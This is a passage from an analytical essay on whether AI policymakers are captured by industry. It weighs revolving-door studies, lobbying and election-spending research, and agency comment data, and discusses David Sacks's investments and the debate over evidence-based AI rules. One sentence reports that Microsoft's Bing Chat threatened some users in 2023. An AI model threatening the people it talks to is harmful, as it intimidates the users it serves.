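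Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted patents to their future employers more often, by 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points depending on the statistical controls, against an average grant rate of 63%. The grant rate was also higher for other firms in the future employer's ZIP code, by 5 points in the strictest comparison. Tabakovic and Wollmann treat these neighbours as firms the examiner might have joined, since people care a great deal about the location of their job.

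Some of this pattern could arise honestly, if an examiner came to admire a firm's work, approved too many of its applications and later applied for a job there. But the extra leniency toward future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, a difference that sincere admiration does not easily explain. Examiners who later left for private practice also favoured firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely to take jobs, but examiners who stayed in government did not. Later patents cited the favoured firms' patents 21 to 27% less often, which suggests that these firms had not simply filed better applications.

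The study's findings fit examiners trading leniency for jobs better than they fit expertise or honest error, but they leave the industry's part uncertain. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that unspoken understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern as explicit agreements. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires intent and action by the industry, and a law firm that hires former examiners for their skill may never have asked for leniency. The examiners who left were also good at other parts of their jobs, and the patents they granted generally received 6 to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. A ban on private work could therefore drive away capable people.

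Even when the average bias is large, a single decision is weak evidence that the official who made it was biased. If leniency raises the chance of a grant from 63% to 71.5%, a lenient examiner is only 1.13 times as likely as a neutral one to grant a given application. An observer who thought an examiner was equally likely to be lenient or neutral should raise the probability of leniency from 50% to only 53% after seeing one grant. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect the bias because they had data on a million applications, far more than anyone has on a presidential adviser's decisions.

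### Securities lawyers and bank regulators

Research on financial regulators has produced more evidence for the expertise explanation. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tracks 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases of misleading accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 58% were still at the SEC and 31% had left for private law firms, which might represent clients against the SEC.

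Since 93% of the cases settled, winning or losing was a poor measure of effort. The study instead measured effort by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal proceedings, and whether he charged the company's chief executive personally. Charging an executive antagonises influential people, so it is risky for a lawyer who wants to please future employers.

SEC lawyers who left for private firms had won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but their other results were similar. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. These firms had the most to gain from a lenient SEC, yet they hired lawyers who had been tough. Compared with lawyers who joined firms in the middle of the specialisation scale, those who joined firms at the 75th percentile had won 28% higher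 damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

Some outcomes, however, were weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. Connections may be more valuable in those settings. deHaan and colleagues also used 195 pairings of lawyers and cases to test whether lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were more lenient. They found no systematic difference, which is evidence against a shared outlook being a major influence on these lawyers.

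deHaan and colleagues couldn't observe whether SEC lawyers spared friendly firms by not charging them, because the SEC doesn't release data on suspects it investigated but didn't charge. They tried an indirect check with cases that had attracted heavy media attention, where staff presumably had less freedom to drop the charges, and found no sign of leniency. Their main result also concerns a lawyer's toughness in general, so, as Tabakovic and Wollmann point out, it can't rule out special treatment for one favoured firm.

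The outlook of the SEC's leaders may matter more than that of its trial lawyers. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on enforcement staff inconclusive and proposed a different approach. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they worried that the careers of SEC division heads could expose the agency to cultural biases. ProMarket reports that none of the SEC's middle or upper enforcement managers in January 2020 had worked for firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders, and that none of the enforcement lawyers the author identified in 2015 left to do traditional work of that kind. Such a staff might well see cases as defence lawyers do, but these figures don't show whether that affects its decisions.

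Bank regulators' careers also seem inconsistent with a simple exchange of leniency for jobs. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for federal or state banking agencies over some 25 years. It compares moves in and out of these agencies with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year. During crackdowns, more regulators left for private jobs and more people joined the agencies. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer regulators should have left at those times.

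Lucca, Seru and Trebbi read this as support for "regulatory schooling", in which officials learn complicated rules and later sell that knowledge. But officials who hope to sell their knowledge could also favour needlessly complicated rules. The evidence covers whole states and agencies, so it can't show whether the people who left during a crackdown were the ones who had been tough. Banks in trouble may also want more compliance staff, whatever those staff did in government. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their test is somewhat naive and can't rule out favours involving individual officials.

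### When the law limits future jobs

Some studies identify ambitious officials by the jobs they eventually took. This method is weak because the official's behaviour may have attracted the offer, or companies may have sought out people who already agreed with them. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) avoids this problem by looking for signs of ambition among people who were still in government.

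Federal law bars senior employees, for one year after they leave, from contacting their former agency on behalf of a new employer and from representing or advising a foreign entity. The law defines seniority by basic salary, and the threshold in 2021 was $172,400. Employees who may want to work in the private sector therefore have a reason to keep their salary just below the threshold.

The payroll records covered 22 million federal employees. At 33 of 166 agencies, salaries clustered just under the threshold more than the government's pay scales could explain. When the economists tried a fake threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed clustering. Salaries at the SEC clustered only after its exemption from the rule ended in 2014. Employees near the threshold also turned down promotions and accepted smaller rises, which makes it more likely that the clustering was deliberate.

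The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of staff at the 33 agencies respond to the incentive and give up an average of 7.4% of their potential pay. Yet of the employees at these agencies whose careers they could follow reliably, only 4.3% ever earned a salary in the $5,000 range just below the threshold. Their draft from three months earlier put the share of staff who respond at 31% and the pay they give up at 15%.

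An official who wants a private job isn't necessarily lenient, so the study also compared SEC lawyers before and after the agency lost its exemption. The sample was 609 enforcement lawyers with salaries within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. After the change, only lawyers above the threshold faced restrictions, which made private work less attractive to them. They became more active relative to colleagues below it, in particular filing more contested lawsuits and more complaints alleging fraud. This favours job-trading over expertise as the explanation.

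One weakness of the comparison is that lawyers could influence which side of the threshold they were on. The share of lawyers below it rose from 64% before the change to 94% afterwards. The few who remained above it may have planned to stay in government and already cared most about enforcement. The study controls for experience and regional office, but neither measures commitment.

The two SEC studies may be compatible. DeHaan and his co-authors measured how hard lawyers pursued a case once the SEC had filed it, whereas the later study also counted how many cases lawyers brought. A lawyer who hopes to move to private practice might bring fewer cases but pursue them aggressively. The studies also cover different periods, so the incentives may have changed.

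A longer ban might not help much. In simulations by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, extending it to two years reduced leniency by only 0.5%, and abolishing it increased leniency by 1.7%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the research, gives almost 3% for abolition, so the result evidently depends on the version of the model. The effects are small partly because employees can keep their salaries below the threshold and partly because former officials who cross it may still advise colleagues behind the scenes.

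### What clients buy from a former insider

Companies also hire former officials as lobbyists, and their fees give some idea of what clients think they are buying. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) found that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a US senator fell by 24% when that senator left office. The fall was about $177,000 on average, according to LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections*. It was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger when the senator had sat on powerful committees.

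A lobbyist still knows tax law and Senate procedure after the senator he once worked for leaves office, so the sudden fall in revenue suggests that clients were paying for access. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an early draft that also found a sharp drop after unexpected departures, though in a small sample. This makes it unlikely that the senator's and lobbyist's careers were just declining at the same time. Part of the fall could still reflect lost expertise, since detailed knowledge of how one senator thinks is also worthless once he has gone.

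Lobbyists' access to politicians is consistent with either explanation of weak oversight. A lobbyist might use a meeting to remind a senator of who funds his campaigns, or to persuade him that a dangerous product is safe. The study measures what clients paid, not how senators voted, so it can't show which of these happened or whether either changed the law.

In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) examined 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 firms. More than half the firms had at least one person who had worked for an executive branch agency. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left government within the previous two years, which Emery and Faccio attribute to the regulator's knowledge. Because hiring former officials is so common, finding one at an AI company is weak evidence of capture.

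### David Sacks and other AI officials

In AI policy, these questions apply to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures. According to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, Trump chose him as White House AI and crypto "czar" in December 2024, the month before taking office. Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days of work a year. He resigned from that role in March 2026 and became a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers.

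Weiss (2025), citing a memo from the Office of Government Ethics, reported in Fortune that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. He also gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Michigan Public (2025). But public documents showed that he and his firm still held more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

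Federal law normally bars officials from matters in which they have a financial interest, but the White House used waivers to let Sacks take part. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* quotes a memo of 5 March 2025 in which the White House counsel, David Warrington, waived conflicts over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Such waivers are supposed to explain why the public benefits from having an industry insider in the job. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public that Sacks's were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis.

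Sacks had made a version of the expertise argument. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee website quotes a post in which he said he wanted to spend half his time guiding policy in Washington and half in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge". The letter also cites reports from December 2024 that his planned role had shrunk because he didn't want to divest from Craft Ventures or take a full-time post that required confirmation. Both accounts could be true. Continuing to work in the industry might keep an adviser's knowledge current and also give him a stake in the policies he advises on.

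Democratic lawmakers and the independent senator Bernie Sanders later sent a letter asking whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit on his temporary post, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office announced in *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025). The letter raised a serious legal question, but it requested information and made no finding. The number of days he worked also has little bearing on why he favoured a given policy.

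Sacks's holdings gave him something to gain, and in one respect this incentive is more direct than the prospect of a job, because an investor can profit without being hired. But the holdings don't establish capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. If an official favours an industry to raise the value of his own shares, and the industry did nothing to bring this about, that is self-dealing. Showing capture would require evidence that companies acted to obtain the policy, perhaps by arranging his appointment or lobbying him once he was in office.

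His beliefs and his investments probably also have a common source. Someone who thinks AI will bring great benefits and little danger has good reason to buy shares in AI companies, and would oppose strict rules even if he owned none. A sincere optimist would therefore hold roughly the same portfolio as someone acting out of self-interest. His refusal to sell is only slightly better evidence of self-interest, since a sincere optimist wouldn't want to sell either.

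Better evidence would come from cases in which Sacks's beliefs conflicted with his financial interests. An investor in small AI companies might profit from a rule that burdened only the largest developers, even if he thought the rule unnecessary. If Sacks consistently opposed such rules, conviction would look like a more likely motive. It would also help to compare his views before he bought an investment, while he held it and after he sold it. His crypto sales allow this comparison, though an unchanged view after a sale wouldn't prove much if he expected to buy again.

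Officials who leave government to work for AI companies, whether they served under Biden or Trump, raise the question that Tabakovic and Wollmann asked about patent examiners. A critic would need to show that the official favored his future employer over its competitors while in office, preferably when he could expect a job offer. If he had pushed for stricter rules that the company disliked, his hiring would be better explained by his expertise. The company might also have hired him because it already agreed with him, in which case his views would explain both his policy and his new job.

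When funders worried about AI safety pay for staff salaries or fellowships, the money could well influence what those staff believe and whom they listen to. But it would normally push them toward stricter oversight, so it is a poor explanation of lax rules. If stricter rules also protected established developers from new competitors, a critic could allege entry-barrier capture, but would still need evidence that the developers had acted to bring about those rules. The funders' sincere fear of AI would not be evidence of that.

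Campaign groups' lists of job moves and financial ties are useful for finding cases, but they don't measure whether those ties changed any decision. The Revolving Door Project published its profile of Sacks in a series about "AI villains", so it had plainly reached a judgment about him. It also campaigns for new rules, and in November 2026 it called for Congress to ban stock ownership by lawmakers, senior officials and federal judges (Revolving Door Project, 2026). None of this makes its facts wrong, but a list that starts with suspected wrongdoers will tend to omit officials who had the same ties but were strict. Without those officials for comparison, nobody can calculate how much the ties matter.

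### What a test on AI officials would need

Tabakovic and Wollmann's method depends on individual decisions that researchers can link to a named person. AI policy often emerges from meetings in which many officials take part, so it is difficult to say who was responsible for a weak rule. The method would probably suit more routine work, such as decisions on export licences for AI chips or government tests of new models. Researchers would need:

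- a record of each decision, with its date, the company concerned and an identifier for each official who worked on it;
- the method for assigning cases, ideally a random one, so that officials couldn't choose easy cases from favoured companies;
- officials' full job histories and dated records of their investments, including those of officials who never joined the industry;
- the dates of job applications, negotiations and offers, including unsuccessful ones;
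- records of investigations that officials dropped and of cases from which they withdrew because of a conflict;
- a later measure of quality, such as accidents or a fresh review by experts who don't know which company or official was involved.

An official's unsuccessful job applications would be especially valuable because they would identify the companies he hoped to join, which Tabakovic and Wollmann had to infer from office locations. If he was lenient only toward those companies, and only while they were hiring, the better explanation would be that he was trading leniency for a job. Leniency toward the whole industry from his first day would suggest that he brought the outlook with him.

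Bias of this kind is difficult to detect because researchers need data on many decisions. Suppose a neutral official approves 63% of applications and a biased one approves 71.5% of those from a future employer, as in the patent data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 470 decisions on future employers and another 470 on other companies. This assumes that the decisions are independent, and repeated decisions by the same few officials would raise the number needed. A licensing office might eventually make that many decisions, but a White House adviser won't. To study an adviser, researchers would have to rely on his private records, the timing of his decisions and the occasions when his beliefs conflicted with his financial interests.

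## Lobbying, election spending and comments to agencies

Companies can also influence officials who will never work for them. They hire lobbyists, spend money on elections and send written comments to agencies. These methods can put pressure on officials, as when a senator expects a company to fund his opponent if he votes for strict rules. They can also give officials information, as when a lobbyist explains why a proposed safety test would fail. An official who gives in to pressure knows that he is weakening the rules, while one who relies on wrong information may do so in good faith, though this is still capture if the company knowingly misled him.

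### Whom lobbyists know and what they know

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) examines what American lobbyists did when politicians changed committees. When a senator moves from the health committee to the defence committee, a health care lobbyist who knows the senator should keep working on health care if he mainly sells knowledge of it, but start working on defence if he mainly sells access to the senator.

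The economists used lobbying reports that named about 37,000 lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. Nobody records which politicians a lobbyist knows, so they treated a lobbyist's campaign donation to a politician as a sign of a personal connection. The median donation was only $500, which seems more like a sign of acquaintance than an attempt to buy a vote. But the measure misses many connections. Of 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress, only 38.6% had donated to that relative.

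Lobbyists followed politicians to new issues. When a politician moved to a new committee, the average lobbyist took up 0.16 of the same new issues. The overlap was 17 to 77% higher for lobbyists who had donated to that politician, depending on the statistical controls. Lobbyists from the other party didn't follow.

Testing for expertise was harder. The test was based on a theory of how an uninformed politician learns from biased advisers. A politician who hears only from people who want looser rules has to guess how much they are exaggerating. If he also hears from a knowledgeable opponent, each side has to be more careful. Politicians who want information should therefore be more willing to deal with the other party's lobbyists when those lobbyists are experts.

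That is roughly what the data showed. Among the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician, about 17% belonged to the opposite party, and among specialists the share was 9 percentage points higher. A politician who only traded favours would seem to have little reason to make this exception for specialists. But the study counted lobbyists as specialists if they did at least a quarter of their work on the same issue every year, which doesn't prove that they understood it. Specialists from the other party were also uncommon, making up 7.6% of the lobbyists connected to a politician, compared with 59.1% for non-specialists from the politician's own party.

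Clients seemed to value connections more than expertise. A relevant specialist on the team raised the price of a lobbying contract by 3 to 5%, while someone with a relevant connection raised it by 8 to 10%. Lobbyists earned more when their party was in power, but specialists didn't earn more when Congress was busy with their subject. These results are consistent with the fall in lobbyists' revenue when the senators they had worked for left office.

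Bertrand and colleagues think that connected lobbyists pass on information as well as applying pressure, and that clients pay extra for these lobbyists because politicians trust them. If so, connections could make honest mistakes more likely. A politician surrounded by friendly lobbyists who have no special knowledge gets little of the cross-checking recommended in the theory, and he may believe a wrong claim about a technology because it came from somebody he has known for years.

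Policymakers who know little about AI depend on this kind of trust. In *Debatable*, a collection of opposing views on the AI industry's influence (Chalfant, 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that governments often don't know which questions to ask and that companies have distinct knowledge of what their models can do. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project agreed that government should gather information from companies but said companies should not write the rules. The two positions are compatible if officials can check what companies tell them, but according to Chilukuri, at present they often can't.

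### Mortgage lenders before the 2008 crisis

Mortgage lending is one of the few fields where researchers have been able to compare companies' lobbying with their risk-taking. Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011), in *A Fistful of Dollars*, matched about 250 companies that had filed lobbying reports with data on almost 9,000 mortgage lenders. They read the reports to find lobbying on mortgage rules and on securitisation, in which lenders bundle loans and sell them to investors. The matched lenders spent roughly half a billion dollars lobbying on these subjects from 1999 to 2006.

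Lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made riskier loans. The average loan in the data was 1.97 times the borrower's income, and the ratio was about 0.15 higher at lenders that lobbied. As lenders spent more on lobbying, they also sold a larger share of their loans and expanded faster. In 2008, more borrowers were behind on their payments in areas where the lobbying lenders had grown the most relative to other lenders. A one-standard-deviation rise in that relative growth was associated with a delinquency rate almost 1.5 percentage points higher.

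Igan and colleagues tested several other explanations. Lobbying on unrelated financial matters, such as money laundering, was not associated with larger loans, so the pattern doesn't seem to reflect political activity in general. When states passed laws against predatory lending, lenders that lobbied reduced their loan-to-income ratios more than other lenders did, presumably because the laws forced them to change more. The economists still warn against interpreting the results as causal, because lenders that already liked risk had more to lose from strict rules and so more reason to lobby.

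Between 1999 and 2006, 93% of the bills that would have tightened mortgage rules never became law, but most bills of every kind fail in Congress. If tighter rules would usually have failed anyway, their failure is only slightly more likely under capture than under honest error, so it is weak evidence of capture. The passage of two major acts that encouraged easier lending is somewhat better evidence, though politicians also had their own reasons to want more people to own homes.

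The study suggests that some lenders were too optimistic. They may have underestimated the chance of a crash and lobbied to tell policymakers what they honestly believed. Others may have wanted quick profits, or hoped that political friends would protect them in a crisis.

Two results count against honest optimism. The gap in loan-to-income ratios between lobbying lenders and others grew in 2005–07, when signs of trouble in the housing market were becoming visible. The lobbying lenders also sold a growing share of their mortgages, when they should have kept more of them if they expected them to do well. Neither result is conclusive, because optimists can misread warning signs for years and a lender might sell good loans to raise money for more lending. Igan and colleagues concede that they can't firmly separate the two motives.

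The study also roughly estimates how lobbying might have helped. Among lenders that were already taking large risks in 1999, those that lobbied had loan-to-income ratios 0.14 higher in later years than those that didn't. Since the same rules applied to both groups, the study attributes this gap to favours for individual companies, such as lighter supervision. Among lenders that never lobbied, those that had started out taking large risks later had ratios 0.16 higher than the rest. The study attributes this gap to looser rules, which helped every risk-taking lender, whether or not it lobbied. On this estimate, favours and looser rules mattered about equally. But the method assumes that lenders that lobbied were otherwise similar in every important way to those that didn't, which is doubtful.

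All of this evidence concerns the lenders. The study would have produced the same results whether regulators sincerely accepted a cynical company's story or gave in to an optimistic company for the sake of its donations.

### How often money wins

If lobbying worked mainly through money, the better-funded side should usually win. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues tested this in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by following 98 randomly selected issues on which organisations had lobbied the federal government for four years. Baumgartner reports 214 opposing or competing sides across the 98 issues in his class slides, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (2008).

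Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Leech, who worked on the original study, and Pfaff note that the interest groups with the most money were mostly not the most likely to win.

However, the 5% figure can easily mislead. If it is a share of variance, as in ordinary statistics, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If half of all sides are rich and half win, that correlation means rich sides win about 61% of the time and poor sides about 39%. A company would gladly pay for those odds. So the study shows that money doesn't decide most fights, but not that it makes no difference.

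Another study, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, seems to contradict it. They compared policy outcomes on more than 2,000 opinion poll questions with the positions of 30 leading interest groups and the 10 industries that lobbied most. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), these groups' positions predicted outcomes substantially better than public opinion did.

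Both findings can be right because they rest on different comparisons. *Lobbying and Policy Change* compares organised sides with each other, and both sides of a fight may include well-funded groups. Gilens and Page compare organised groups with the public, which has no lobbyist of its own. So AI companies could often lose to Hollywood studios or other technology companies and still do better than the ordinary people who want more oversight.

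*Lobbying and Policy Change* also found that Washington strongly favours existing policy. A company that opposes a new safety law therefore starts with an advantage over one that wants it. If a strict law passed, its supporters would have the advantage, because the companies opposing it would have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

A study of active fights can also miss earlier influence. If lawmakers don't introduce a bill because they expect companies to defeat it, there is no fight to record. This is one reason research has not settled how much lobbying matters. In *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the field, Bombardini and Trebbi write that the main unsolved problems are how to measure lobbying's effect on the policies governments choose and how far it moves those policies away from the public's interests.

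### What AI companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

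These sums are fairly modest by the standards of other industries. The mortgage lenders in the study by Igan and colleagues together spent an average of about $62 million a year on mortgage rules alone. However, that total covers about 250 lenders, while the AI figure covers just three companies. The AI figure also includes all of their lobbying, some of it on matters that have little to do with safety.

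The increase came while members of both parties were criticizing AI and Congress was considering new laws. The American Action Forum, a nonprofit, counted at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress and classed about half as attempts to reduce harm. Companies lobby more when government threatens to regulate them, whether they want to block the rules, shape them or explain why they won't work. So the rise in spending is about as likely if officials are honest as if they are captured. Lobbying in the summer of 2026 also can't explain decisions that officials made in 2024.

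The companies spending this money take different positions on regulation, and some favour more oversight, according to an article by the Project On Government Oversight. Critics still often treat all of the money as opposition to regulation. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called for mandatory rules, but a company can support one bill and fight another, so Anthropic's whole budget should not be counted as money either for or against stricter rules.

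Lobbying reports give the amount spent and the subjects, but not which side the client took. One could adapt the method that Igan and colleagues used for mortgages, which divides a company's spending equally among the issues it listed. Suppose a company spends $900,000 and lists a safety bill that it publicly supports, a liability bill that it publicly opposes and a bill on chip exports. The method would count $300,000 for stricter safety rules, $300,000 against stricter liability and $300,000 as something else. Equal shares are a guess, and the company's lobbyists may take different positions in private, but the result would still be more informative than a single total.

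Politicians who hear from AI companies with opposing views may also be better informed. The theory that Bertrand and colleagues tested implies that companies have to be more careful when a knowledgeable rival wants the opposite policy. When all the large developers agree on an issue, such as keeping their own liability low, there is no such rival, and an honest official is more likely to form mistaken beliefs.

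### Spending on elections

AI companies have also begun to spend on elections, partly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give directly to candidates. Chalfant reported in April 2026 that Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry, had backed five House Democrats that week and planned to spend on both parties. Build American AI, an affiliated group, argues that rules written without the industry's help would soon be obsolete.

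Election spending can weaken oversight without corrupting anyone or changing anyone's mind. If a super PAC helps elect a candidate who already believes AI is safe, he will vote against strict rules out of conviction. He would be honestly mistaken, but he might hold office only because of the industry's spending. Judging such a case requires knowing why he won as well as what he believed.

The money can also frighten politicians who never receive any of it. A legislator who sees a super PAC help defeat a colleague may drop his own bill. Dal Bó and Di Tella modelled this kind of threat. A small amount of spending could therefore have a large effect, and researchers can't judge that effect by counting only the races in which a group spent money.

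Support for candidates from both parties is hard to interpret, because a group might give it either to gain access to whoever wins or to back every candidate who shares its view of AI. The choice of races would be more revealing. A group that spends on incumbents who sit on important committees but face no serious opponent appears to want access, while one that spends on a close race between candidates who disagree about AI appears to be trying to influence who wins. The same test applies to groups that want stricter rules. Their money can also help elect people with mistaken beliefs, though those mistakes would lead to too much oversight rather than too little.

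### Comments on AI rules

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from the public and consider them before they issue the final version. They also ask for comments while they are still gathering information. The comments are public, so researchers can see what companies told the agency.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used comments to agencies to look for information capture, in which companies gain control of a regulator through the volume and complexity of what they send it. They collected 40 dockets (the files for proposed rules or requests for information) from 10 federal agencies. They left out mass mailings, extra attachments and comments shorter than two pages, which reduced 13,698 comments to 2,664. An AI model then extracted the citations. It found between 81% and 90% of the citations in a sample that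 the researchers had marked by hand, depending on the type.

Companies cited fewer sources than most other organisations. A company's comment of typical length cited about four. The table compares the number of sources in comments of equal length, with companies set at 1.

| Who commented | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Companies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
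| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 3.33 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 2.84* |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.19* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from companies.

Companies did not stand out for citing their own work either. More than half of the organisations cited themselves at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of these citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were companies. When companies cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues present this as a pattern for further study.

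The study finds little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. This is useful evidence against the view that companies overwhelm agencies with citations, but the design leaves out some of what information capture would involve. The study compares comments as if they were all the same length, whereas an agency has to read the whole of each one. In the study's model, doubling the length of a comment multiplies the number of citations by about 2.4. A company that cited fewer sources than a university at equal length could therefore cite about as many by writing twice as much, and the agency would have twice as much to read. The study also leaves out extra attachments. Most of these were duplicates or supplementary documents such as research papers, but a company that wanted to overwhelm an agency might well put its material there.

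Trade groups cited more than three times as many legal sources as companies did, and they often represent those same companies. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two may divide the work, with a company describing its experience and its trade group supplying the legal argument. If so, their comments together make up the industry's case, which looks better supported by evidence than the companies' comments do alone.

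Citations are also an imperfect measure of useful information. The same article mentions a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A company could supply unpublished data about its own models without citing anything, and an official might find that more persuasive than a long list of articles. These files also don't record private meetings, where a company can explain such data and answer questions.

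The study makes no claim about influence, since many of the dockets have not yet led to rules. Tran and colleagues summarise research on other subjects, which has produced mixed results. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence over rules. Later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence over the final rule.

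Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text of the rule. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect themselves in court, where they may have to show that they considered the objections. If an agency cites OpenAI or Nvidia many times, it may therefore have followed their advice, or it may have been preparing for a lawsuit from them.

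Love's and Yackee's findings can both be true, because an agency may mention hundreds of comments but act on only a few, most of them from businesses. Acting on a business's comment isn't proof of capture, since the business might have pointed out a real mistake. For AI, the best test would be to take each change between a proposed rule and the final one, find out who asked for it, and have independent engineers judge whether it improved the rule. This would separate good advice from bad, but it would miss any influence that came before the proposal.

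### Whether to wait for more evidence

Companies and officials who oppose a new AI rule often say there is too little evidence that it is needed. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of advanced AI, because they saw "little scientific evidence" of the mass casualties it was meant to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill, called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new kind of regulation until researchers understood what dangers AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

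A group of seventeen researchers and technologists led by Rishi Bommasani took the more qualified position that the evidence should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. This is sensible if a rule would be expensive and hard to reverse. Speculation about a new technology is often wrong, and a government that acts on a wrong theory of the danger can burden harmless products and miss harmful ones.

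Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from collecting that evidence. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's AI search assistant, Bing Chat, threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. The most serious dangers may also leave no evidence until it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings.

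They add that the industry helps produce the evidence. Technology companies employ many AI researchers and fund many of the others. The Bommasani article did not disclose that five of its seventeen signatories had ties to companies. One of the five was a vice president of AI research at Meta. The omission was serious, but it doesn't show that the article's argument was wrong or that the five didn't believe it.

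Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change and Lofgren's letter side by side, and ask readers to guess which is which. The striking resemblance is weak evidence of motive, since honest doubters would sound the same. The comparison also includes only historical cases in which the danger turned out to be real. To know how often a demand for evidence is a bad sign, we would also need the cases in which the alarm was false.

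The two sides disagree less than the phrase "evidence-based" suggests. Casper and colleagues object above all to delaying rules that would make companies more open and accountable, and they propose 15 regulatory goals to help governments find and study AI risks. The Bommasani article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, but didn't specify the role of regulators. The main remaining dispute is whether governments should compel companies to provide information before there is strong evidence of harm.

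A simple calculation suggests that a cheap rule can be worth adopting even when the disaster it guards against is unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster would cost 1,000. A reporting rule costs 1 and would prevent a tenth of the damage because warnings would arrive sooner, so it is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. A licensing rule costs 100 and would prevent half of the damage, so it is worth having only if the chance is above 20%. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% should support the first rule and oppose the second. The amount of evidence a government needs therefore depends on what the rule would cost and how much it would help. If the government held both rules to the same high standard, it would not get the reports it could use to check whether 5% is right.

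If people who ask for more evidence sincerely want to know how dangerous AI is, they should usually support affordable ways to find out, such as mandatory incident reports or tests by outsiders. They should also be able to say in advance what result would change their minds. A company that demands proof of harm while fighting every rule that could produce it probably wants delay. But a company could have an honest objection to a particular reporting rule, such as the risk of exposing security weaknesses, so its record across several proposals is more informative than its position on one.

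Tran and colleagues think that the small number of sources in the AI industry's comments conflicts with its calls for evidence-based policy, and that those calls may be a delaying tactic. But their industry category includes every kind of business that commented, so the companies that ask for evidence may not be the ones that cite so little. It would be fairer to follow each company's comments over time and check whether it offers evidence for its own claims as readily as it demands evidence from others.

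## Records of what officials believed: financial regulation before 2008

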